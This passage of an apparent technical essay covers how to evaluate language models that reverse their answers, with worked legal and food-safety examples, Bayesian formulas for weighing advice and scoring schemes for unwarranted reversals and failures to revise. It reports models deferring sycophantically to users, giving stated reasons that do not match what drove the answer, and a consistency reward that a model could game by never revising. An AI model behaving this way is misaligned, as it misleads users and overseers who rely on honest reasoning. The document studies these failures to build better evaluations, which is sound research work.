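6. Check whether the original support was strong enough to survive. Compare it with the update, then strengthen it and ask again. Some updates outweigh the original reason, so enough extra support should bring the old conclusion back. Others make the original reason beside the point, and more of the same support should change nothing.

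Repeating, isolating and removing show what caused the change, but not whether it was a good reason. A reviewer who relies only on these steps will approve any reversal that has a clear cause.

### Two reversals under review

Suppose a reviewer asks a model whether a buyer in England who signed for a £120 coat and received it must pay, and the model says yes. The reviewer then adds that the buyer is 16 and already owns several good coats, and the model changes its answer to "need not pay". The model gives the same two answers when the reviewer repeats both questions.

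The update contains two facts, so the reviewer tests each alone. If the only new fact is that the buyer owns several coats, the model's answer is still "must pay", as it should be. If the only new fact is that the buyer is 16, the answer is that the buyer probably doesn't have to pay, but that it depends on whether the coat is a necessary. The buyer's age is therefore a reason against payment, and owning several coats rules out the exception for necessaries. When the reviewer removes both facts, the answer is "must pay" again.

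In the mirrored case, the shop refuses to deliver and the 16-year-old sues. The rule protects only the minor, so the shop should lose. If a model explained its reversal with "a contract with someone under 18 has no legal effect", that explanation would imply that the shop wins. The model would have reached the right answer about the coat for a legally incorrect reason. The explanation "the contract binds the adult but not the minor" gives the right result in both cases.

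Finally, the reviewer adds three witnesses to the signature. Nobody disputes that the buyer signed, so the answer should still be "need not pay", and the reversal was warranted.

Suppose someone asks whether cooked chicken left on a warm kitchen counter overnight is safe to eat. The model answers no. The user adds that the chicken was organic, and the model answers that it should be fine because organic chicken carries fewer harmful bacteria. Here too, the change persists and the old answer returns when the reviewer deletes the word "organic".

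The update fails at step 3. Learning that the chicken is organic gives no reason to doubt how long it was out or how warm the kitchen was. Bacteria multiply on cooked organic chicken as they do on any other, so the inference from a warm night to unsafe food still holds. Being organic is also no evidence that this plate of chicken is safe.

The reviewer can test the reversal by asking about an organic beef stew left out on the same night. If the model says to throw the stew away, it isn't applying the reason it gave for changing its answer about the chicken. The reviewer can then strengthen the original evidence by supposing that the chicken sat out for two days in August. If the model still says that organic chicken is fine, it is letting the word "organic" override evidence that the word has no bearing on. The reversal was unwarranted, but the same change of answer would have been reasonable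 if the user had added that the chicken went into the fridge after half an hour, because that would have contradicted a premise of the original answer.

### Invented distinctions

A serious objection to tolerating any reversals is that no two cases are identical, so a fluent model can always name some difference between them. If any difference is enough to justify a reversal, the reviewer will never find an unwarranted one. Lawyers have long had this worry about judges. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* describes the Legal Realists' view that a judge typically prefers an outcome before looking at the precedents and can find something among them to justify it.

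Models do produce arguments of this kind. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it answered no 198 times out of 200. When asked in separate conversations whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no 126 times out of 200, although the correct answer is yes. In one of these answers, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

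Either argument might be acceptable on its own. But if places on different continents can't be south of one another, the first answer's comparison of hemispheres was meaningless too. The model applied this principle only where it supported "no".

A real distinction should predict the model's answers to other questions, so the reviewer can ask the model for its reason and build new cases from it. *Position* (2026) describes a version of this test in which the evaluator rewrites the original question around the factors the model called decisive, then checks whether the new answer follows the rule implied by its reasoning. If a model excuses a tenant from a late fee "because the bank's payment system was down", it should also excuse a less sympathetic tenant in the same situation, but not one whose bank was working normally.

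Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how well stated reasons predict other answers. They gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether two patients with slightly different records have heart disease. Five other models then tried to predict each model's second answer from its first, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

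Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes. If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped predict how the models would answer. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. The rate was highest for the smallest models and around 7% for the leading ones.

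In one of those failures, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and said that, when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Gender isn't part of the stated principle, so GPT-5.2 should have stayed on course both times.

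Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. This is a problem for reviewing contested reversals, which often depend on values as well as facts. Some of the prediction errors occurred because models answered the same question differently on different runs, but tests on two models suggested that this explained less than half of the shortfall.

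A model can pass this test by applying a bad distinction consistently. If it always accepts a landlord's account over a tenant's when the two conflict, and gives that as its reason, the reason predicts its answers perfectly but doesn't justify any of them. The reviewer has to catch this at step 3 by asking whether the difference between landlord and tenant bears on the conclusion.

A good distinction can also lead to a wrong prediction because it has exceptions. "The buyer is under 18" justifies the reversal about the coat, but it predicts the wrong answer for a 16-year-old who has no winter coat. Before calling a distinction invented, the reviewer should check whether the mirrored case contains a further defeater. Some distinctions rest on a combination of facts so unusual that almost no other case can test them. The reviewer may then have to judge the reason on its merits alone, and experts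 may disagree.

### Why the stated reason may not be the operative one

Even a reason that passes these tests may not be what changed the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), written reasoning explains a decision only if altering an important step would alter the answer and no critical cause is left out. A model can produce plausible legal reasoning that hides a bias learned in training, and that reasoning fails both requirements.

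Arcuschin and colleagues compared answers to 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as which of two films came out later. Some models leaned towards "yes" or "no" for a whole type of question and then wrote arguments to fit, sometimes changing a film's release date between the two answers. The share of pairs that met the researchers' criteria for this pattern ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. The researchers acknowledge that different wording may instead have led the models to recall different facts, but they think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they found traces of the bias in a model's internal state before it had written any reasoning.

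Another reason for caution is that a stated reason can predict a model's behaviour quite well without being the reason the model acted on. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the replacements were nearly as useful for predicting behaviour. The predictive gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. A model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about the model that another model's explanations lack, but most of their predictive value came from giving any sensible rationale for the answer.

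Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for doing this, then asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. Running the edited prompt shows directly whether the behaviour changes, so the six steps rely on changing the question rather than on the model's account of itself.

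The reviewer should record separately whether the update justified the new answer and whether the model's stated reason fits its behaviour in the other cases. The update can justify a reversal even if the stated reason doesn't fit the model's behaviour in the mirrored case, but that mismatch is still a fault that could produce a bad reversal elsewhere.

### Pressure and evidence

A user who asks "Are you sure?" adds no fact about the subject. The question is evidence of an error only if users ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones, and if the difference is slight, the evidence is weak. An expert's disagreement, with an explanation, may be much stronger evidence.

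*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires a model to keep its answers the same when someone merely asserts authority, but to respond when the evidence in front of it changes. The second requirement is needed because a model that ignores everything would meet the first.

If an adviser's accuracy is known, an evaluator can calculate how much the adviser's disagreement should matter. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model's confidence in its own is p, and an adviser who is right with probability a chooses the other one. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives:

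New confidence = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 90% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to about 79%, and it should keep its answer. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to about 32%, and it should change its answer. In general, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence.

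Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this standard. They asked each model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that other model was. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B when it could not see its first answer.

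| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, yet its disagreement was usually enough to change the model's answer when the model's confidence was below 77%. Averaged over all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it only slightly too far.

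Opposing advice changed the model's answer 39% of the time when its first answer was visible to it, and 85% of the time when that answer was hidden. An evaluator could therefore describe the model as stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether the test showed it the first answer.

Advice from users seldom comes with an accuracy rate, so Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used each model's own probabilities as the standard. They asked the model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the other answers determine what the last probability should be. They asked for that last probability again after saying that a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and again after saying "I believe" it would. The topics included moral judgments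 and how a negotiation would end.

Anyone's opinion might be weak evidence, so the third person serves as a control. For Llama 3.2 3B, changing the believer from a third person to the user was equivalent to moving a probability from 50% to about 65%. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was equivalent to a move from 50% to about 52%. GPT-4o-mini responded much more to someone holding the opinion than to whether that person was the user.

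The user's opinion sometimes moved a model closer to the Bayesian answer. This happened when the model had reacted too weakly to the evidence and the opinion pushed it further in the same direction, cancelling part of the error. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason, and a reviewer who checks only the final answer would miss it. However, their Bayesian standard gives the user's opinion no weight, so a reviewer applying it would wrongly fault a model for taking a well-informed user's opinion into account.

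Newer models also weigh opinions as evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions, along with a claim supporting one of the answers. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a source with a better record. It made little difference whether they expected the user or only an independent grader to see the answer, which suggests they weren't simply trying to please the user.

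Undue deference is hard to remove without also removing some warranted deference. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 often resisted good corrections along with bad ones.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained four small open models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, training made Llama 3.1 8B 33 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a relevant passage. The models accepted the same passage less readily when the user presented it as a personal opinion. Ma and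 colleagues score these changes against an answer key, so their figures don't show whether a model was justified in trusting a convincing passage that turned out to be misleading.

When a flagged reversal follows a user's challenge, the reviewer can use step 2 to separate the effect of the challenge from the effect of any new evidence. This takes three versions of the user's message: one with only "Are you sure?", one with only the new evidence, and one with both. If the bare challenge changes the answer as often as the full message does, the evidence probably didn't cause the reversal. The reviewer should also check what supports the evidence, because a user can misreport a result. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup tool's result influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output.

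### How experts should review

The legal cases need reviewers who know the law, and two 2026 studies are relevant to how to use their time. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of freedom of expression. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the court's on 22 cases and rated how thoroughly the model covered each of four legal steps.

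The quality of the model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction was correct, with a correlation of 0.08. Correct predictions scored an average of 4.27 out of 5 for thoroughness, and wrong ones 4.20. Giving the model an expert's step-by-step guide improved its reasoning but not its predictions, which were right 77% of the time, the same as if it had always predicted a violation. If a reversal ends at the court's actual verdict, a reviewer therefore still knows very little about whether the model reasoned its way there.

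*Tergek v Türkiye* shows what such a reviewer can contribute. A Turkish prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that these differ from published books, because loose pages can hide messages and staff can't reasonably check large numbers of them. The distinction is real because it doesn't depend on who the prisoner is or what the pages argue, and it suggests a different answer for a single page that a guard could check in a minute. GPT-5.4 missed it, and a reviewer with no sense of how a prison works might have dismissed it as an excuse.

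The court also found the restriction lawful partly because neither side disputed the point, but the model had not been told this. If the reviewer judges the model by the information it had, that difference shouldn't count against it.

Raina and colleagues also had three language models do the same rating task as the students. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, but their thoroughness scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. This may be partly due to noise in the human scores. The students were usually within a point of each other, but nearly all their ratings were high, which left little variation for the models to match. Even so, agreement among several AI judges can't replace an expert's opinion. The written answer also leaves much out, since GPT-5.4 used 1,700 to 3,500 tokens per case on internal reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI could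 read.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of collecting expert judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 produced legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, and 51 lawyers either scored the results against a detailed rubric or chose the better of two. Rankings from the paired choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores. A paired choice typically took just under two minutes, and a rubric score took nearly five.

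The advantage is smaller than those correlations suggest. In individual comparisons, the lawyers chose the better work 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores identified it 54.2% of the time. The better work also tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which piece was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference was associated with length, though longer legal work may sometimes be better.

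Neither study asked experts to review reversals, but the same methods should work for them. The evaluator can show an expert the best case for keeping the old answer and the best case for changing it, at similar length, and ask which one the stated facts support better. The expert should choose before seeing which answer the model gave. The six steps can then serve as a short rubric for recording where the weaker case fails, since a preference alone doesn't show this. A close case needs more than one expert, because the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study matched the majority of their peers only 66% of the time.

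## Scoring unwarranted reversals and failures to revise

The simplest way to summarise a model's results across many pairs of questions, so that it can be compared with other models, is a consistency score, the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer before and after the update. This score can rank a model that makes mistakes above one that makes none.

### A thousand pairs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then asks each one again with an update. In 300 pairs the update defeats the original conclusion, so the answer should change. In the other 700 it should stay the same. The model answers every first question correctly, then makes these choices:

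| | Keeps its answer | Reverses its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer should stay** | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| **Answer should change** | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| **Total** | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

A check that flags every reversal raises 275 flags, of which only 35 (12.7%) are errors. It also misses all 60 failures to revise, because the two answers in those pairs match.

The model's consistency score is 72.5%. A perfect reasoner would reverse 300 answers and score 70%, so the model scores higher despite making 95 mistakes.

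The evaluator should instead report two rates, each with its own denominator:

- **Unwarranted reversal rate** = wrong reversals ÷ pairs where the answer should stay = 35/700 = 5%
- **Failure-to-revise rate** = answers wrongly kept ÷ pairs where the answer should change = 60/300 = 20%

The table compares the model with three systems that ignore the update. One of them reverses its answer at random in 27.5% of pairs.

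| System | Consistency score | Accuracy after the update | Unwarranted reversals | Failures to revise | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 72.5% | 90.5% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Always keeps | 100% | 70% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always reverses | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Reverses at random | 72.5% | 59% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 50% |

The consistency score does not distinguish the model from the random system. Accuracy does, but it depends on the mix of questions. If 900 of the 1,000 answers should stay the same, a system that never revises is 90% accurate. The average of the two error rates is 50% for all three inattentive systems, whatever the mix. But it weights both errors equally, and a tool that advises on medicines may do far more harm by ignoring a newly reported allergy than by changing its advice over an irrelevant detail. The evaluator should therefore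 publish both error rates, even if a ranking needs a single number.

The share of flags that are errors also depends on how many pairs call for a reversal. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 pairs did, and the model's two error rates stayed the same. The model would make 80 warranted reversals and 45 unwarranted ones, so 36% of the flags would be errors instead of 12.7%.

### Wrong first answers and third options

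Models get some first questions wrong, which complicates scoring. A model that wrongly answers "no", and answers "no" again after a defeater has made that correct, gets the second question right without revising anything. Dhanda therefore counts only pairs in which the first answer was right. The "inertia rate" is the share of answers the model kept when it should have changed them, and the "over-flip rate" is the share it changed when it should have kept them.

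When models are scored only on pairs where they answered the first question correctly, each model is scored on a different set of questions. A weak model that gets only the easy first questions right is tested only on easy updates. The evaluator should report how many pairs were used to calculate each model's rates, and compare two models on the pairs where both started correctly.

If a third answer is possible, such as "undecided", a model can also err by revising too far. For example, the right answer may change from "yes" to "undecided" while the model changes its answer from "yes" to "no". This error needs its own rate because the model did revise its conclusion, but to the wrong answer.

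A model can also avoid over-flips by always giving the third answer, "uncertain". Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that did this on all of Dhanda's edited problems, had an over-flip rate of zero. Dhanda therefore also reports an abstention rate, the share of revised answers that are "uncertain", which was 100% for this model.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) uses a different pair of measures for models that hear other models' answers. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. These measures suit questions with one fixed answer, but would not suit the coat example, where the right answer changes. The harmful revision rate also includes cases where good but misleading evidence leads a model to a wrong answer.

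### DERELAB

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) measured resistance to defeaters. Its software generates general rules about invented things, such as a "Kitylu", so that a model cannot answer from memory. It then reveals one new fact at a time. After each fact, the model is asked whether the information so far supports a hypothesis, and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". The main test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

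A program computes the right answer at every step, using a theory of inheritance that John Horty published with two colleagues in 1990. Under this theory, more specific information overrides more general information, and the answer is "unknown" when the evidence is evenly matched. Nobody has to label the questions by hand, but the answer key is only as reliable as the theory. A theory that let a reasoner choose either conclusion when the evidence is evenly matched would give some different answers.

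There are two kinds of problem. Default reasoning problems use chains of general rules with exceptions, and sometimes sources that differ in reliability. Inheritance problems use categories whose properties pass down to their members unless something blocks them.

The researchers sort each update by the model's own previous answer and the effect the update should have:

| Condition | Previous answer | Proper effect of the update | What it tests |
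|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Strengthens the hypothesis | Accepting welcome evidence |
| C2 | Yes | Weakens the hypothesis | Giving up a conclusion |
| C3 | No | None, though it sounds negative | Reacting to negative wording |
| C4 | No | None, and it sounds neutral | Ignoring an irrelevant fact |
| C5 | Unknown | Strengthens or weakens | Moving off the fence |

Their main measure is the difference in accuracy between the first two conditions:

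BiasGap = accuracy in C1 − accuracy in C2

A large positive gap means the model handles evidence for its conclusion much better than evidence against it, which the researchers call confirmation bias. A gap of zero is not necessarily good, since a model could be equally bad at both.

The table gives results for default reasoning. For its last column, the researchers asked separately whether each C2 update strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect.

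| Model | Accuracy in C1 | Accuracy in C2 | BiasGap (points) | C2 updates correctly called weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 94 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 67 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 67 | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 55 | 85.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 9 | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 1 | 70.8% |

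On default reasoning problems, GPT-5.1 almost never gave the right answer after being given a fact that should have defeated its "yes". On inheritance problems, it was right after 71.2% of such updates. It had to reply with a single word, and Sadhu and colleagues do not list it among the configurations that reasoned before answering.

Reasoning before answering seems to matter a great deal. When Qwen3-32B could think first, its accuracy on defeating updates rose from 30.7% to 87.3%, but its accuracy on supporting updates fell by more than nine points. Reasoning does not guarantee revision, however, since GPT-5-mini also reasoned before answering and got only 20.3% of the defeating updates right.

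Several models recognised that an update weakened the hypothesis but did not revise their answer. GPT-5-mini identified 95.4% of these updates as weakening, yet gave the right answer after only a fifth of them. Some of its errors may have been changes to "unknown" when the right answer was "no". In the parts of conversations where the right answer changed between start and finish, GPT-5-mini ended on its original, now wrong, answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. Accuracy in C2 does not distinguish between failing to revise an answer and revising it incorrectly.

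The order of the questions also affected the result. The models normally said whether the hypothesis still held before describing the update's effect. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed this order for six models, Gemma-4-31B's success at recognising weakening updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Much of the apparent understanding therefore depended on having just answered the other question. The researchers did not repeat this test on GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, which had the widest gaps between recognising a weakening update and acting on it. The bias persisted in the reversed order. Qwen3-32B's gap grew to 82 points, and a Gemma model that had shown no gap in the usual order now had one of 26 points.

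Wrong changes after irrelevant updates followed a different pattern. Sadhu and colleagues measured them on branching inheritance problems, where a fact about one branch should not affect another. On the easier problems, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36.2% of irrelevant updates, Llama-3.1-70B after 15.2% and GPT-5.1 after 0.9%. GPT-5.1 would therefore score nearly perfectly on a test made up only of irrelevant updates, but such a test would not measure how it handles defeaters.

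Even this measure can make a model look better than it is. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, wrongly switched after only 4.2% of irrelevant updates, but only 45.1% of its answers after those updates were right. It was mostly keeping answers that were already wrong.

Sadhu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026. A single model's results differed so much with and without extended thinking that the figures for GPT-5.1 do not reliably predict how those models would perform.

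### Belief-R and the suppression task

Belief-R, the dataset that *Belief Revision* introduced in 2024, was an earlier attempt to score both abilities. Each problem starts with a rule and a fact, then adds another rule, as in the earlier example of the student with an essay to write. The rule about the library staying open is supposed to change the answer from "she will study late" to "she may or may not". A rule that she will also study late if she has textbooks to read is supposed to leave the answer unchanged, because having textbooks to read is another reason to study late.

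The dataset has 1,074 problems in which the answer should change and 670 in which it should stay. Its main score is the unweighted average of a model's accuracy on the two groups. GPT-4 Turbo answered 16.8% of the first group and 86.7% of the second correctly, for an average of 51.7%, the highest of the eight large models tested. A system that reasoned perfectly from the first two premises and ignored the third would average 50%. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

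Averaging the groups was a good decision because pooling all 1,744 problems would have given a score of 61.6% to a system that always answered "she may or may not", compared with about 43.6% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Developers have long since replaced these models, and the labels now deserve more attention than the scores. The library problem comes from a psychology paper, Byrne's *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989), which studied how an added premise can stop people from drawing an inference they would otherwise accept. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, by Cariani and Rips, reports that almost all of Byrne's participants accepted the conclusion from the first two premises, but only 38% accepted it after reading the sentence about the library staying open. Across similar experiments, about half of participants still accept the conclusion after a premise of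 this kind. Premises like the one about textbooks have hardly any effect.

The label "she may or may not" matches the majority answer in Byrne's experiment, but it would count roughly half the people across the later experiments as wrong. The question in Belief-R is also about what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true, and in strict logic the original conclusion still follows. A model that keeps its answer may be following the question's exact wording, but it would still be scored as failing to revise.

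Researchers disagree about why people withdraw the conclusion. Bonnefon and Hilton treat the sentence about the library as a precondition phrased as a conditional. On that reading, the speaker means that she can study there only if it stays open, so doubt is the proper response. Cariani and Rips keep the classical idea of validity and argue that each new statement can change which situations a listener considers. When the library's hours are mentioned, the listener also considers situations where it closes early, in which the first rule may fail. They also point out that people still withdraw the conclusion when told to judge strictly whether it follows, so careless reading of the instructions does not fully explain the effect.

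An evaluator can avoid this dispute by writing a question on which the theories agree, which is easier than settling it. One example is "she normally studies late in the library when she has an essay", followed by "the library is closed tonight".

Belief-R's method of choosing labels has two further problems. Five people labelled each question, and their agreement was 0.573 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. The dataset keeps only the questions on which at least four of the five agreed, about 65% of them, which raised agreement to 0.697. This kind of filtering is common practice, but it removes contested questions without settling which answer is right. It also keeps some contested questions by chance, because if people are evenly split between two answers, at least four out of five labellers will still agree 37.5% of the time.

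The other flaw is that people labelled only half of the problems. The rest run the inference backwards, from "she will not study late" to "she has no essay", and the researchers carried the labels over from the forward versions. But backward inferences are harder for people, so those labels needed their own test. According to Cariani and Rips, between 41% and 81% of participants accept backward inferences even without a third premise, depending on the study.

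### Measuring random variation

Some reversals have nothing to do with the update, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. If it gives its more common answer with probability s, two fresh answers to an identical question differ with this probability:

2 × s × (1 − s)

If a model gives the same answer to a question 14 times out of 20, its s is about 0.7, and two of its answers will differ about 42% of the time. A check that asks the question once before the update and once after would report a "reversal" that often even if the update were blank.

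Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found variation like this on hard cases. They asked each model 20 times about each of 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts in which the judges had split two to one, with the models set to be as predictable as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. These are old models, and the disputes were summarised by another model instructed to make both sides' arguments equally strong, which probably made the questions more evenly balanced than the real cases.

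A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently on different runs. Neither answer in a pair was a reasoning error on its own, but no update had justified the change, and two clients with identical facts could have received opposite advice. The evaluator should report this as a reliability problem, separately from unwarranted reversals.

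The evaluator can estimate how often answers vary at random by asking the original question twice, in separate conversations and with the same settings as the main test. Suppose the two answers differ in 3% of the 700 pairs where the answer should stay the same. Then roughly three percentage points of the model's 5% unwarranted reversal rate are random variation, and about two are a response to the updates.

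Unstable questions have to be identified separately for each model. Only 24 of the 500 legal questions were unstable for all three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared, so a list from one model is little help in predicting which questions will be unstable for another.

Timing matters too, because a provider may change a model between trials. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) ran six trials over 30 days and asked each question twice per trial, so their design can pick up these changes as well as variation within a day. In one example, the correct probability that a patient with a positive test had a disease was about 3%, and a Llama model answered 85% on one attempt and 5% on another. An evaluator who asks all the original questions in March and all the updated ones in May could mistake the effect of a new model version for an effect of the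 updates. Asking the original and updated questions in mixed order on the same days avoids this.

The choice of questions also adds variation. Sadhu and colleagues generated 20 sets of 30 conversations and found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on easy default reasoning averaged 70.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two equally good models tested on different sets of that size would differ by more than five points about one time in six.

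### Having experts label a sample

Before relying on a check, the evaluator should find out how often its flags are right. This requires subject experts to label a random sample of pairs without seeing the model's answers, the expected answers or which pairs the check flagged. They should answer each version of the question, not just say whether the answer should change. It helps to give some experts only the original version, because anyone who sees both may assume the added fact matters.

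The sample has to include pairs that the check did not flag, since the failures to revise are among them. Suppose the experts read 100 of the 275 flagged pairs from the worked example and find 13 real errors. The estimated false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are not errors, is 87%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the share of real errors among flagged pairs could plausibly be from 8% to 21%, but even 21% is far too low for the check to serve as a measure of error.

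If experts also read 100 of the 725 unflagged pairs and find eight failures to revise, the best estimate for all 725 is 58. The plausible range is about 30 to 110, so getting a precise failure-to-revise rate means paying for more labels. It is cheaper to generate pairs whose answers a program can compute, and have experts check only that the written questions match the problems the program solves.

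The experts will sometimes disagree, and raw agreement is a poor measure of how often, because two people who each mark a random 70% of pairs as "should stay" will agree 58% of the time. The evaluator should use a measure that corrects for chance, then read the disputed pairs to find out why the experts disagreed. If they understood a sentence differently, rewriting it may be enough. If they understood it the same way but disagree about the law, no single label is right.

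Disputed pairs can stay in the results if the evaluator scores them both ways. If some experts think 20 of the 35 reversals scored as unwarranted were in fact warranted, accepting their view lowers the unwarranted reversal rate from 5% to 15/680, or 2.2%. Reporting "between 2.2% and 5%" is more honest than choosing a side, and it shows how much the result depends on the experts' disagreement.

### Allowing "undetermined"

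Both the experts and the model should be able to answer "undetermined". Otherwise, when the facts don't settle a question, the experts have to guess and the model has no way to give the correct answer.

Adding an uncertainty option can make models less likely to change a belief even when they should. *MuSeToM* (2026) tested four models on 90 short story problems, each with a cue that either should or should not change an earlier belief. The option reduced wrong changes after misleading cues from 41.7% to 35.0%, but it caused a larger drop, from 76.7% to 59.2%, in changes after cues that called for one.

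An evaluator who compared only the wrong changes would conclude that the "undetermined" option had improved the models' reasoning. Results from tests with and without the option are therefore not comparable, and any test that includes it should report how often each model used it. The test also needs some questions where "undetermined" is the right answer and many where it is wrong, so that a model loses marks if it gives that answer whenever a question is difficult.

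### When the score becomes a reward

A flawed score in a report misleads readers, though they can question it. It does more damage when developers use it as a reward, because training then changes the model to raise the score.

Suppose a developer gives the model in the worked example one point for each pair in which its two answers match. It starts with 725 points. Correcting its 35 unwarranted reversals alone would raise this to 760, while correcting its 60 failures to revise alone would lower it to 665. Correcting both would leave it with 700. The model would earn the maximum of 1,000 by never changing its answer. Training on this reward would therefore teach it to ignore defeaters, including the buyer's age in the coat example, while its consistency score improved.

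A reward that covers only one kind of pair has a milder version of the same fault. Ma and colleagues distinguish messages that only express disagreement from messages that supply new information, and the models they trained to resist pressure also became worse at accepting corrections. Developers need to include both kinds of message in training, rewarding the model for keeping its answer when a message only expresses disagreement and for revising it when a message supplies new information.

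The two kinds of pair should also have equal total weight. In the worked example, each answer rightly kept scores 1/700 of a point and each answer rightly changed scores 1/300. A perfect model scores two points, while a model that always keeps its answer, or always reverses it, scores one. If "undetermined" is an option, it should score only when it is the right answer. If the reward treated it as compatible with every correct answer, the model would learn to answer "undetermined" every time.

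Mistakes in the labels matter more in training than in testing, especially if they follow a pattern. If every problem like the one about the library is labeled "may or may not", a model can learn to give that answer whenever it sees a second "if", even when the new condition doesn't affect the conclusion. Random mistakes are less harmful because they give the model no consistent rule to learn.

Rewarding correct revision can work. Deveci and colleagues more than doubled a small model's success on new problems by rewarding answers that their argumentation software had verified. But that software checked each answer against the arguments in the problem, rather than only comparing answers with each other. Even training on correct answers may teach a narrow skill. Park and colleagues trained models to handle withdrawn facts on one task, and the models improved only slightly on others.

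Developers should keep some tests out of training and measure the rates of unwarranted reversals and failures to revise on them after each round. Different people should write these tests, on different subjects from those used in training. If unwarranted reversals fall while failures to revise rise, the model is becoming more resistant to changing its conclusions, and the developer should correct the reward before training further.
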